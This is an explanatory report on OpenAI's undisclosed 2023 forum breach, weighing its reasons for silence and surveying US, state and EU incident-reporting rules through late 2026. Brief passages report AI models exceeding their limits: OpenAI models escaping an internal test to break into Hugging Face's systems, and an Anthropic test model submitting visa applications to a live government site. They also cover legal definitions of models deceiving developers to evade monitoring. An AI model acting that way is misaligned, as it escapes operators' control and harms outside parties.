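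The strongest argument for treating nationality as relevant is that governments can pressure citizens abroad, for instance by threatening relatives at home. But most people from any country will never face such pressure, and states can also recruit spies who have no family there. A company that watched only its Chinese employees would miss threats from other countries. The OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recording device, for example, was a Saudi citizen.

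Limits on access, such as the compartments RAND recommends, avoid much of this problem because they apply to everyone, regardless of nationality. The company can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as large uploads to a personal account, without considering where the employee comes from. But limits on access slow work down, and a company racing its competitors may be reluctant to accept the delay.

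## Were OpenAI's reasons for silence good ones?

OpenAI's executives decided in 2023 to tell neither the public nor the FBI about the breach. *The New York Times* reported their reasoning in two sentences, and OpenAI has never set it out in full. Spelled out, with the unstated steps filled in, the argument for not telling the public runs as follows:

1. The hacker took no information about customers or partners.
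2. The public needs to hear about a breach only if it exposes such information (unstated).
3. Therefore the public did not need to know.

The argument for not telling the FBI is longer:

1. The hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.
2. A theft by such a person does not threaten national security.
3. The FBI needs to hear only about breaches that threaten national security (unstated).
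4. Therefore the FBI did not need to know.

Later reports, such as SecurityWeek's, say OpenAI didn't tell the FBI because it saw no threat to national security. The Times did not connect the two, so OpenAI may have had some other reason.

### Customer data as the test

The claim that the hacker took no customer data is plausible, since employees used the forum to talk about technology, but employees discussing a new model may also mention the clients testing it. The claim also depends on how well OpenAI could reconstruct what the hacker read. Some messaging systems record who logged in but not which posts they opened. In *OpenAI Hack Underscores a New Target for Data Thieves* (2024), Joe Nicastro of the software company Legit Security asked whether OpenAI knew the extent of the attack. OpenAI has not published what it checked.

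An incident from the same spring shows how the company behaved when users' data was at risk. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a bug in open-source software that fetched user information through a shared pool of connections. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and another user could receive it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge in cancelled requests.

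Some users then saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. It later found that the bug might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few people's details had reached a stranger, but it still contacted the affected subscribers, apologised and published a technical explanation. That post appeared on the Friday of the same week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*.

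OpenAI could hardly have hidden the bug, because ChatGPT had gone offline and users could see the strange titles. But it also announced the payment problem, which was much harder for users to notice. Within weeks, it told its staff about the forum breach but kept the news from the public. It may already have known about the breach when it promised ChatGPT users it would work to rebuild their trust, but no account includes the date it found out.

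The two cases suggest that OpenAI's rule was to tell the people whose data an incident exposed. The rule makes sense as a way to protect privacy. A subscriber who hears about a leak can watch for fraud or replace a card, but most people could have done nothing about stolen research discussions.

But some outsiders who had lost no data could have used the information. One was the US government, which was restricting exports of advanced chips to China and could not take a breach into account if it had never heard of it. GZERO Media pointed out that the government would need to change its approach if China could steal what it needed from companies with lax security.

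Business customers also had reason to want to know about the breach. Devin Coldewey noted in TechCrunch that hundreds of major companies use tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, often giving them access to internal databases (reposted by Low (2024) as *GenAI Training Datasets Are A Very Valuable and Vulnerable Hacker Target*). A customer who knew about the forum break-in could have asked OpenAI harder questions or shared less data, though the break-in does not show that those databases were unsafe.

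Other AI developers might have had the same weakness. When OpenAI found the ChatGPT bug, it sent a fix to the maintainers of the faulty software, which helped everyone else who used that software. But it has never disclosed the "underlying issue" behind the forum breach, so other companies could not check whether they had it too.

The public's interest is less direct. In February 2023 OpenAI warned that advanced AI could do grievous harm to the world if it went wrong. That warning about its future products gives people a reason to care whether the company can keep its designs secure, even if its current ones are fairly harmless.

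### How investigators identify an intruder

Attribution means working out who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Investigators usually start with traces in the victim's systems, such as internet addresses, login times and malicious software. They compare these with traces from other intrusions, because hackers often reuse servers and code and keep the same working habits. To name a person, investigators may need records showing who rented a server or opened an email account. To find out whether that person works for a state, they may need payment records, private messages or intelligence from inside a government.

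A company has its own logs and can hire a security firm that has seen many other intrusions, but it usually has no access to the suspect's bank records or messages. "No known ties to a foreign government" can therefore mean either that investigators looked in the right places and found nothing or that they had no way to look.

States also pretend to be private individuals. In 2016 someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker who had broken into the computers of the US Democratic Party. In an indictment two years later, American prosecutors alleged that Russian military intelligence officers had invented him.

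An example with invented figures shows how little the absence of visible ties to a state proves. Suppose a state is behind 10 per cent of intrusions at companies like OpenAI. Investigators find no visible ties in 60 per cent of the state cases, because states hide their involvement. They also find none in 90 per cent of the private cases, while in the other 10 per cent the private hackers happen to look like state ones.

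Out of 1,000 intrusions, 900 are private, and 810 of those show no ties. The other 100 are the work of states, and 60 of those show no ties. That makes 870 cases without visible ties, of which 60 are really state operations. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(state | no ties) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.87 ≈ 7%

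Finding no ties has lowered the probability of a state operation from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. The executives would still have been right to think that the hacker was probably a private individual, but they would have thought so before the investigation began. The result changes if states target AI companies more often, or if the investigators are better at finding ties:

| State share of intrusions (all figures invented) | State cases in which investigators find no ties | Probability of a state after finding no ties |
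|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 60% | 22% |
| 30% | 10% | 5% |

OpenAI may have had better evidence than this. If it had identified the hacker and knew how that person had found the forum, it could have been nearly certain that no state was involved. But knowing the hacker's name would also have given it a stronger reason than most companies have to call the FBI, because agents could have questioned the suspect and searched for the stolen posts. If OpenAI did not know the hacker's name, it had much weaker grounds for believing that the person had no ties to a state.

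### Private hackers and state buyers

Even if the hacker acted alone, a foreign government could have obtained the stolen material afterwards. In the 1980s, West German hackers broke into American military computers and sold what they found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

More recent cases show how regular such trade can become. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for China's security ministries. Prosecutors said i-Soon charged the ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes chose targets itself and looked for a government buyer later. On the day of those intrusions, there was no government order for an investigator to find.

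A hacker may not know who the customer is. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two Russian intelligence officers with directing criminal hackers in a campaign that included stealing data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, was a 22-year-old in Canada who broke into email accounts for anyone who paid. His lawyers said he had not known he was working for Russian intelligence.

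In July 2024 the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told Jackson that state-backed criminal groups and mercenaries were "aggressively targeting AI vendors". He gave no examples, but if he was right, it was a mistake to treat private and state hackers as separate threats.

The OpenAI engineer charged over a hidden recorder in 2026 is similarly hard to classify. He was an employee, but AsiaOne reports that a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with him and wanted to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. This does not establish that the Saudi government was involved, but it shows that the first description of a suspect may leave out the most important facts.

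The executives' first premise may well have been true, but it did not show that the theft was harmless to national security. They also needed to know what the hacker had done with the posts, and no one has reported that they knew.

### What the FBI could have added

OpenAI could have reported the breach to the FBI without first deciding whether a foreign government was behind it. The bureau also investigates crimes that don't threaten national security. Hacking into a company's systems is a crime whoever does it, and so is stealing trade secrets for a private rival. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023, mostly about ordinary fraud.

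The bureau could also have helped answer that question. With a court's approval, agents can obtain records from email providers, hosting companies and banks. They can compare an intrusion with others that victims have reported in confidence, ask foreign police for help and check a suspect against classified intelligence. They can also seize a suspect's computers, which may show whether anyone else received the stolen files. A company can sometimes get records through a civil lawsuit, but it cannot search a suspect's home, and American law forbids it to hack the intruder in return.

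Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the purpose of incident reporting is to produce information, "not to require that it be known before a report is ever sent". They were writing about reporting laws and a later incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems, but the argument applies equally to a human hacker. If the executives decided against calling the FBI because they saw no link to a government, they relied on a judgment the FBI was better placed to make.

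The FBI might have achieved little even if OpenAI had reported the breach. Clifford Stoll, the astronomer who tracked West German hackers, wrote that the bureau showed little interest at first because the known financial loss was tiny. Agents may be unable to arrest a suspect abroad, and an investigation can take years. OpenAI's report would also have competed for attention with many others from companies that had lost money or customer data.

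Reporting also has drawbacks. A company has to preserve its logs, pay lawyers and take engineers away from other work to answer questions. It loses some control over what happens next, and if prosecutors bring charges, court papers may reveal the breach.

Those costs are probably small compared with the possible harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report costs $200,000 and that the stolen material would do $100 million of damage if a hostile state got it. If the chance of that is 7 per cent, the expected damage is $7 million, and the report is worth making if it reduces that damage by about 3 per cent. However, the company would pay for the report, while much of the damage would fall on people outside it. Executives who count only the company's losses may therefore decide against a report that would benefit the country.

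### The best case for silence

OpenAI said that it had identified and fixed the problem. If so, the intruder could not have come back the same way, with or without an announcement. An announcement might have encouraged others to try, by showing that someone had got in and that employees' discussions were worth stealing. It could even have helped the thief sell the stolen posts, by giving buyers less reason to doubt that they were genuine.

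The company also apparently had no legal duty to report a theft of this kind, and its silence was common among victims of cybercrime. In January 2023 the FBI said that only about 20 per cent of the victims of Hive, a criminal group it had secretly infiltrated, had reported the attacks to law enforcement. Those victims had a stronger motive than OpenAI to do so, because Hive had locked their files and the FBI could give them the decryption keys.

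OpenAI told its whole staff and its board about the breach, although a company that wanted above all to avoid embarrassment could have told far fewer people. Telling employees was useful because they could look out for further attacks and criticise the company's security. It also meant that hundreds of people knew, so the executives could not count on keeping the breach secret.

This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's decision not to announce the breach publicly in April 2023, at least while it was still investigating. The defence weakens with time. A short statement some months after the repair, without technical details, would have revealed little about OpenAI that attackers did not already assume.

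The same points do much less to justify keeping the breach from the FBI. A confidential report would not reveal a weakness to other hackers or confirm to a buyer that the posts were valuable. Fixing the flaw does not recover what the hacker has already copied. The lack of a legal duty shows only that OpenAI was legally allowed to stay silent. Unless the executives had evidence they have not shared, they should have called the FBI.

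### How experts and commentators reacted in July 2024

Few commentators thought the theft itself was a disaster. Coldewey, in the article that Low reposted, called the hack superficial and far short of access to internal systems or models in progress. He accepted that OpenAI could choose whether to report it, but thought silence did not inspire trust, which the company badly needed. *OpenAI Hack Underscores a New Target for Data Thieves* also noted, as a consolation, that the hacker had reached only a discussion board.

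Others were more critical of the silence. Jack Berkowitz of the data-security company Securiti AI said of OpenAI, "They are not obligated to report, but boy you should." He warned that companies with a history of hiding things attract attention from regulators, according to *Is OpenAI Truly Safe* (2024), an article from the technology publisher Techstrong. Mitch Ashley, Techstrong's chief technology officer, said OpenAI should not be excused for failing to disclose the breach promptly. Anand Kashyap, head of the security company Fortanix, suspected that the problems went deeper than OpenAI had admitted.

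The harshest criticism came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to regulate AI, in *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024). The group said the decision not to inform the government suggested that OpenAI could not be trusted to own up to its mistakes. It called for mandatory breach notification, independent audits and penalties for negligent security. It also claimed that the theft of cutting-edge AI technology and sensitive user data was only a matter of time. One break-in at a forum is weak evidence for that prediction, but the criticism of OpenAI for not informing the government does not depend on it.

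Many of the critics worked for companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. None appears to have had inside knowledge of the breach, so their technical guesses add little to the Times report. But they did not need that knowledge to judge whether OpenAI should have disclosed the breach.

Some blamed business in general. Rich Wilding, a partner at the consultancy Co-Created, said that young companies often move fast and break things, and that OpenAI was not the only one. Steve Benton, who studied threats at the security company Anomali, thought that other breaches were almost certainly going undisclosed. He called it "just commercial reality" that a company protecting its brand will disclose only what it must.

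## What did the law require in 2023, and what does it require now?

No law appears to have required OpenAI to report the 2023 theft to anyone. California, New York and the European Union have since written reporting rules for frontier developers, but these deal mostly with harm done by AI models. A repeat of the theft would probably trigger none of them. The closest rule requires public companies to tell investors about serious cyberattacks, and it would apply to OpenAI only if the company listed its shares.

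The table applies each set of rules to the forum breach, on the facts that *The New York Times* reported.

| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Would the 2023 facts qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Companies that hold residents' personal data | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies by state | The people affected and sometimes state officials | No, unless the posts contained such data |
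| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, from December 2023 | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it matters | The public | No for a private company, possibly for a listed one |
| Federal critical infrastructure law of 2022 | Companies in critical sectors, once final rules apply | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | The federal cybersecurity agency | Not in 2023; possibly under the draft rules |
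| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state's Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | No |
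| Article 55 of the EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | The EU's AI Office | Probably not |
| White House task force's demand, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials | Perhaps, but the demand is not law |
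| Federal incident practices, October 2026 | Nobody; the practices are voluntary | A control incident or near miss | None that binds | Federal agencies | No |

### Why no duty applied in 2023

All 50 US states have laws that require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). California's law covers a person's name combined with a social security number or medical details, and an email address combined with its password. A forum post signed with an employee's name would not be covered. If someone had pasted a colleague's login into the forum, OpenAI might have had to notify that colleague, but it would not have had to tell anyone about the stolen research.

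Privacy law can be strict about small leaks. In July 2023 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, a little under $3,000, for failing to report promptly that the ChatGPT bug of March 2023 had exposed the details of 687 Korean users. Privacy regulators had no grounds to act on the forum breach, though the information exposed in it may have been far more valuable to a thief.

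The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, adopted its rule on disclosing cyberattacks in July 2023 and applied it from December, months after OpenAI had told its staff about the breach. The rule covers only public companies, so it would not have applied to OpenAI anyway. The general ban on securities fraud also protects investors in private companies, but it applies to misleading statements, and a company does not usually break it by staying silent.

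Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. The act gives companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the duty begins only when CISA's final rules take effect. CISA published draft rules in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules and moved the target to May 2026. Merken and Scarcella's September 2026 survey of AI companies' duties omits the act, which is weak evidence that the rules were still not in force.

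The draft could apply to a company like OpenAI because it would require most larger companies in information technology, one of the critical sectors, to report incidents. They would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, or any unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or software supplier. If the 2023 hacker got in through the forum's supplier, a repeat of the breach might have to be reported even if the stolen posts were of little value.

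American law does not generally require crime victims to call the police, but actively hiding a crime can be an offence. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. While the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining Uber's security, Sullivan had arranged to pay hackers who stole user data and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI paid its intruder or misled an investigator.

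In October 2023, President Joe Biden imposed the first federal reporting duty on frontier developers, ordering companies training the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights. His order did not require them to report breaches, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both requirements apply to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

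A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

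The 2023 breach fits none of these. The hacker apparently took no weights, nobody is known to have been hurt, and no model escaped control or deceived anyone.

To argue that SB 53 covers the theft, a lawyer would have to rely on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The loss has to come from a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. The theft does not meet this requirement, whatever the forum posts were worth, because a person copied them. Property includes intangible property, which might cover a trade secret, but a fall in the value of the company's shares does not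 count as lost property.

Under SB 53, theft of weights is not reportable either unless someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and secretly used it to speed up its own weapons research, the developer would have nothing to report until the theft led to a death or injury. Even then, the developer might never find out that its model was the cause.

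Lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 53's whistleblower protections kept a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that leads to property loss, but that definition does not extend the company's own duty to report.

Under SB 53, only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for ignoring it. OpenAI is well above the revenue threshold today. In early 2023 it might not have counted as a frontier developer, because the research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took only about a fifth of the computing operations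 the definition requires.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights. The law does not require them to describe how they protect algorithmic secrets. But a large developer that breaks its own framework can face the same fine as one that fails to report an incident. If OpenAI promised in its framework to tell the government about stolen research, California could enforce that promise.

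The public would learn little from a report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although officials may share them with other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines information from the reports and omits company names. Members of the public can also report incidents, without waiting for the company, through a portal described on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office has no duty to review their reports.

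In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is consistent with the law's definitions. An attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can qualify only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

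A company can still face legal trouble over an incident it had no duty to report. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards, as Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, according to the law firm Wiley's article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the bill containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

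The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. The 2023 breach would not count as one in New York for the same reasons, and neither would a theft of weights that injured nobody.

The earlier text was broader. According to the New York State Senate, it covered the theft of model weights even if no one was injured, provided that the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It also covered critical failures of technical or administrative controls on the same condition. A lawyer could have argued that the forum breach was such a failure, but would have struggled to show that the theft of a few discussions made critical harm more likely.

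New York's deadline is stricter than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that it happened, even if it has not formally concluded that it did. As in California, only large developers face fines, but New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They are confidential, with an annual summary starting in 2028. The office may consider extra reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask about thefts that fall outside the definition, although a developer might argue in court that officials cannot use regulation to restore what lawmakers removed.

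### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act presumes a model has such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

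The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Stolen information is not on the list, but a company that signs the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for providers of general-purpose AI, agrees to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model was involved.

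The theft of design secrets could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, because the Code lists the copying of model weights and cyberattacks only as examples, introduced by the word "including". But the deadline applies only if "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, directly or indirectly. A hacker doesn't need the company's model to read a forum, so the deadline would probably not apply to the 2023 breach, even if the stolen posts explained exactly how to build the next model.

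This wording could produce odd results. If the hacker had used ChatGPT to write an email that tricked an employee into giving up a password, OpenAI's model would have been indirectly involved, and the same theft might have become reportable.

The Code is much stricter about stolen weights than either state law. The developer must report a serious theft within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Its first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of the resolution.

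The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but the duty in Article 55 is law. That duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Hugging Face incident happened in July 2026, when the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, and also notified the EU of a separate episode involving a wiki.

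Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. A company could have two grounds for not reporting a similar incident. First, the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that it need not report what an unreleased model did during a test. The Code's commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle", but the Code cannot extend the act. Second, a company that has not signed the Code could rely on the act's own definition, under which an intrusion that causes no serious harm is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

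### How the deadlines would work together

The rules set different time limits, which start at different moments. Suppose a listed American developer finds out on Wednesday 3 March 2027 that someone has copied the weights of a model it sells in Europe. On Friday 5 March it decides that investors would consider the theft important. On Monday 22 March it learns that criminals used the stolen model in an attack that injured a hospital patient. The attack is already over by then.

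| Rules | What starts the clock in this invented case | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Learning of the theft, 3 March | 8 March |
| SEC rule | Deciding that the theft matters to investors, 5 March | 11 March |
| RAISE Act | Learning of the injury, 22 March | 25 March |
| SB 53 | Learning of the injury, 22 March | 6 April |

California, where many of these companies are based, would receive its report last, more than a month after the theft was discovered. Neither state would be entitled to a report if nobody were hurt. If the thief had taken forum posts instead of weights, the company's only remaining duty would probably be to tell investors.

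### The federal measures of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration set out several expectations about incident reporting, but none is legally binding. In its documents, it calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, who has called it "morally binding", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the administration and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company could miss a deadline without breaking the law.

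In October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a live government website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

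The task force adopted its charter at that meeting, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

This process might cover a theft like the one in 2023, because that was clearly a hack. But the task force's demand concerned incidents involving companies' models, and a company could argue that its discussion forum is not a model. The scope may become clearer, as the task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should deal with advanced AI.

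On 16 October three federal bodies published advice on AI agents that act outside their instructions. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, and CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices are voluntary, as Townsend (2026) stresses in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

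The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies explain in a footnote that a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without being told to. The 2023 breach was only a cybersecurity incident, because a person attacked OpenAI and no AI agent is known to have been involved.

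The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. OpenAI is not known to have done any of these after the forum breach. The practices did not exist in 2023 and were not written for that kind of event, but they show that federal agencies now consider notifying the government part of a competent response to a failure of control.

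Voluntary federal guidance could become binding through state law. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, state officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer can then choose to follow the federal version, but once it tells the state that it will, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. The October practices could qualify only if officials judged their reporting standards strict enough.

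Merken and Scarcella note that the FTC can also pursue companies for deceptive practices, which might include hiding known security weaknesses while presenting an AI system as safe. This power gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say in public, but it does not set a deadline for reporting a breach.

The task force may also be trying to make reporting less risky. It has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent sells software for building apps and is not a strong source on federal policy. If its account is right, this would be a step towards a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they report promptly and candidly. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

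### Pending bills

In Congress, one bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. Senators were also considering whether to require companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under one proposal, the secretary of commerce could demand evidence of those steps. As described, the reporting bill would cover many control incidents that cause no harm and that state law does not cover, but it would not cover the theft of research notes by a person.

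California may widen its own rules. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to turn them into law, and Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

Developers might also have to report less than they do now if Congress passed a weak reporting rule that displaced the states' rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration wants a single national law in place of differing state ones.

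### What a stock market listing would change

Anthropic filed a registration document with the SEC in October 2026 for a planned public share sale. Once a company has listed, it must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The statement must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. Unlike a report to California or New York, this statement is public. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US attorney general can delay publication if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

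The SEC's definition of an incident is broad enough to cover the 2023 breach. It includes unauthorised events that put at risk the confidentiality of any information in a company's systems, so stolen research counts as well as stolen customer data. It is harder to decide whether the breach was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC has said that damage to a company's competitiveness can make an incident material. A frontier developer's value depends heavily on being ahead of its rivals, so the theft of a major unpublished method could easily qualify.

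Even if OpenAI had been a listed company in 2023, its executives might have decided that the forum breach was not material and said nothing. But they would have had to decide without unreasonable delay and be ready to defend the decision later to the SEC or to shareholders, which a private company does not have to do.

Listing would not force a company to announce every old breach, but it would make some omissions legally risky. In 2021 the SEC fined the education publisher Pearson $1 million, partly because it had described a data breach as a hypothetical risk when one had already happened. If OpenAI prepared to list and warned investors that hackers might steal its research, its lawyers would have to consider whether to disclose that a hacker already had. They could reasonably leave it out if the posts stolen in 2023 no longer had any commercial value.

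## How have AI developers handled later incidents?

AI developers now disclose more incidents than OpenAI did in 2023, sometimes within days. Most of these disclosures concern control incidents, in which an AI system oversteps its operator's limits. No developer appears to have voluntarily announced that a person had stolen its unpublished research.

### Security breaches since 2023

The incident most like the 2023 theft came in July 2026, when three researchers from the start-up Hacktron got from OpenAI's public forum into its internal code repository. The 2023 intruder apparently never reached the code. Deutscher reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) that sources told *The Wall Street Journal* the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets".

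The researchers started on 23 July and got into the forum two days later through a flaw in another company's software. A separate weakness in OpenAI's login system then let them take over employees' accounts, through which they reached the repository. They reported the problem the same day. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). Deutscher dates these events to June, but the researchers used a model that Anthropic did not release until 24 July.

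Accounts differ slightly on what the researchers saw. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, writes that they proved their access without reading source code. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经, in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), reports that OpenAI checked its records and found that they had read a limited amount of private code.

The case became public on 17 September, 54 days after the report, when Hacktron published its findings. Security researchers usually wait before publishing so that companies have time to make repairs, and many other companies used the same faulty component. This delay is easier to justify than OpenAI's silence in 2023, though the public still learned of the case from the researchers who had got in rather than from OpenAI.

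OpenAI might never have noticed the intrusion if the researchers hadn't reported it. Hacktron tried related flaws on several large companies and says only Shopify noticed. A thief who found the same route could have copied the code without OpenAI knowing there was a breach to disclose. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500, and Trent argues that the same access would have been worth far more to a hostile buyer.

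OpenAI faced a suspected insider theft in autumn 2026. Around 30 September, its staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested an engineer on 9 October and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. A court unsealed the complaint on 13 October, and the US Department of Justice announced the case that day in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

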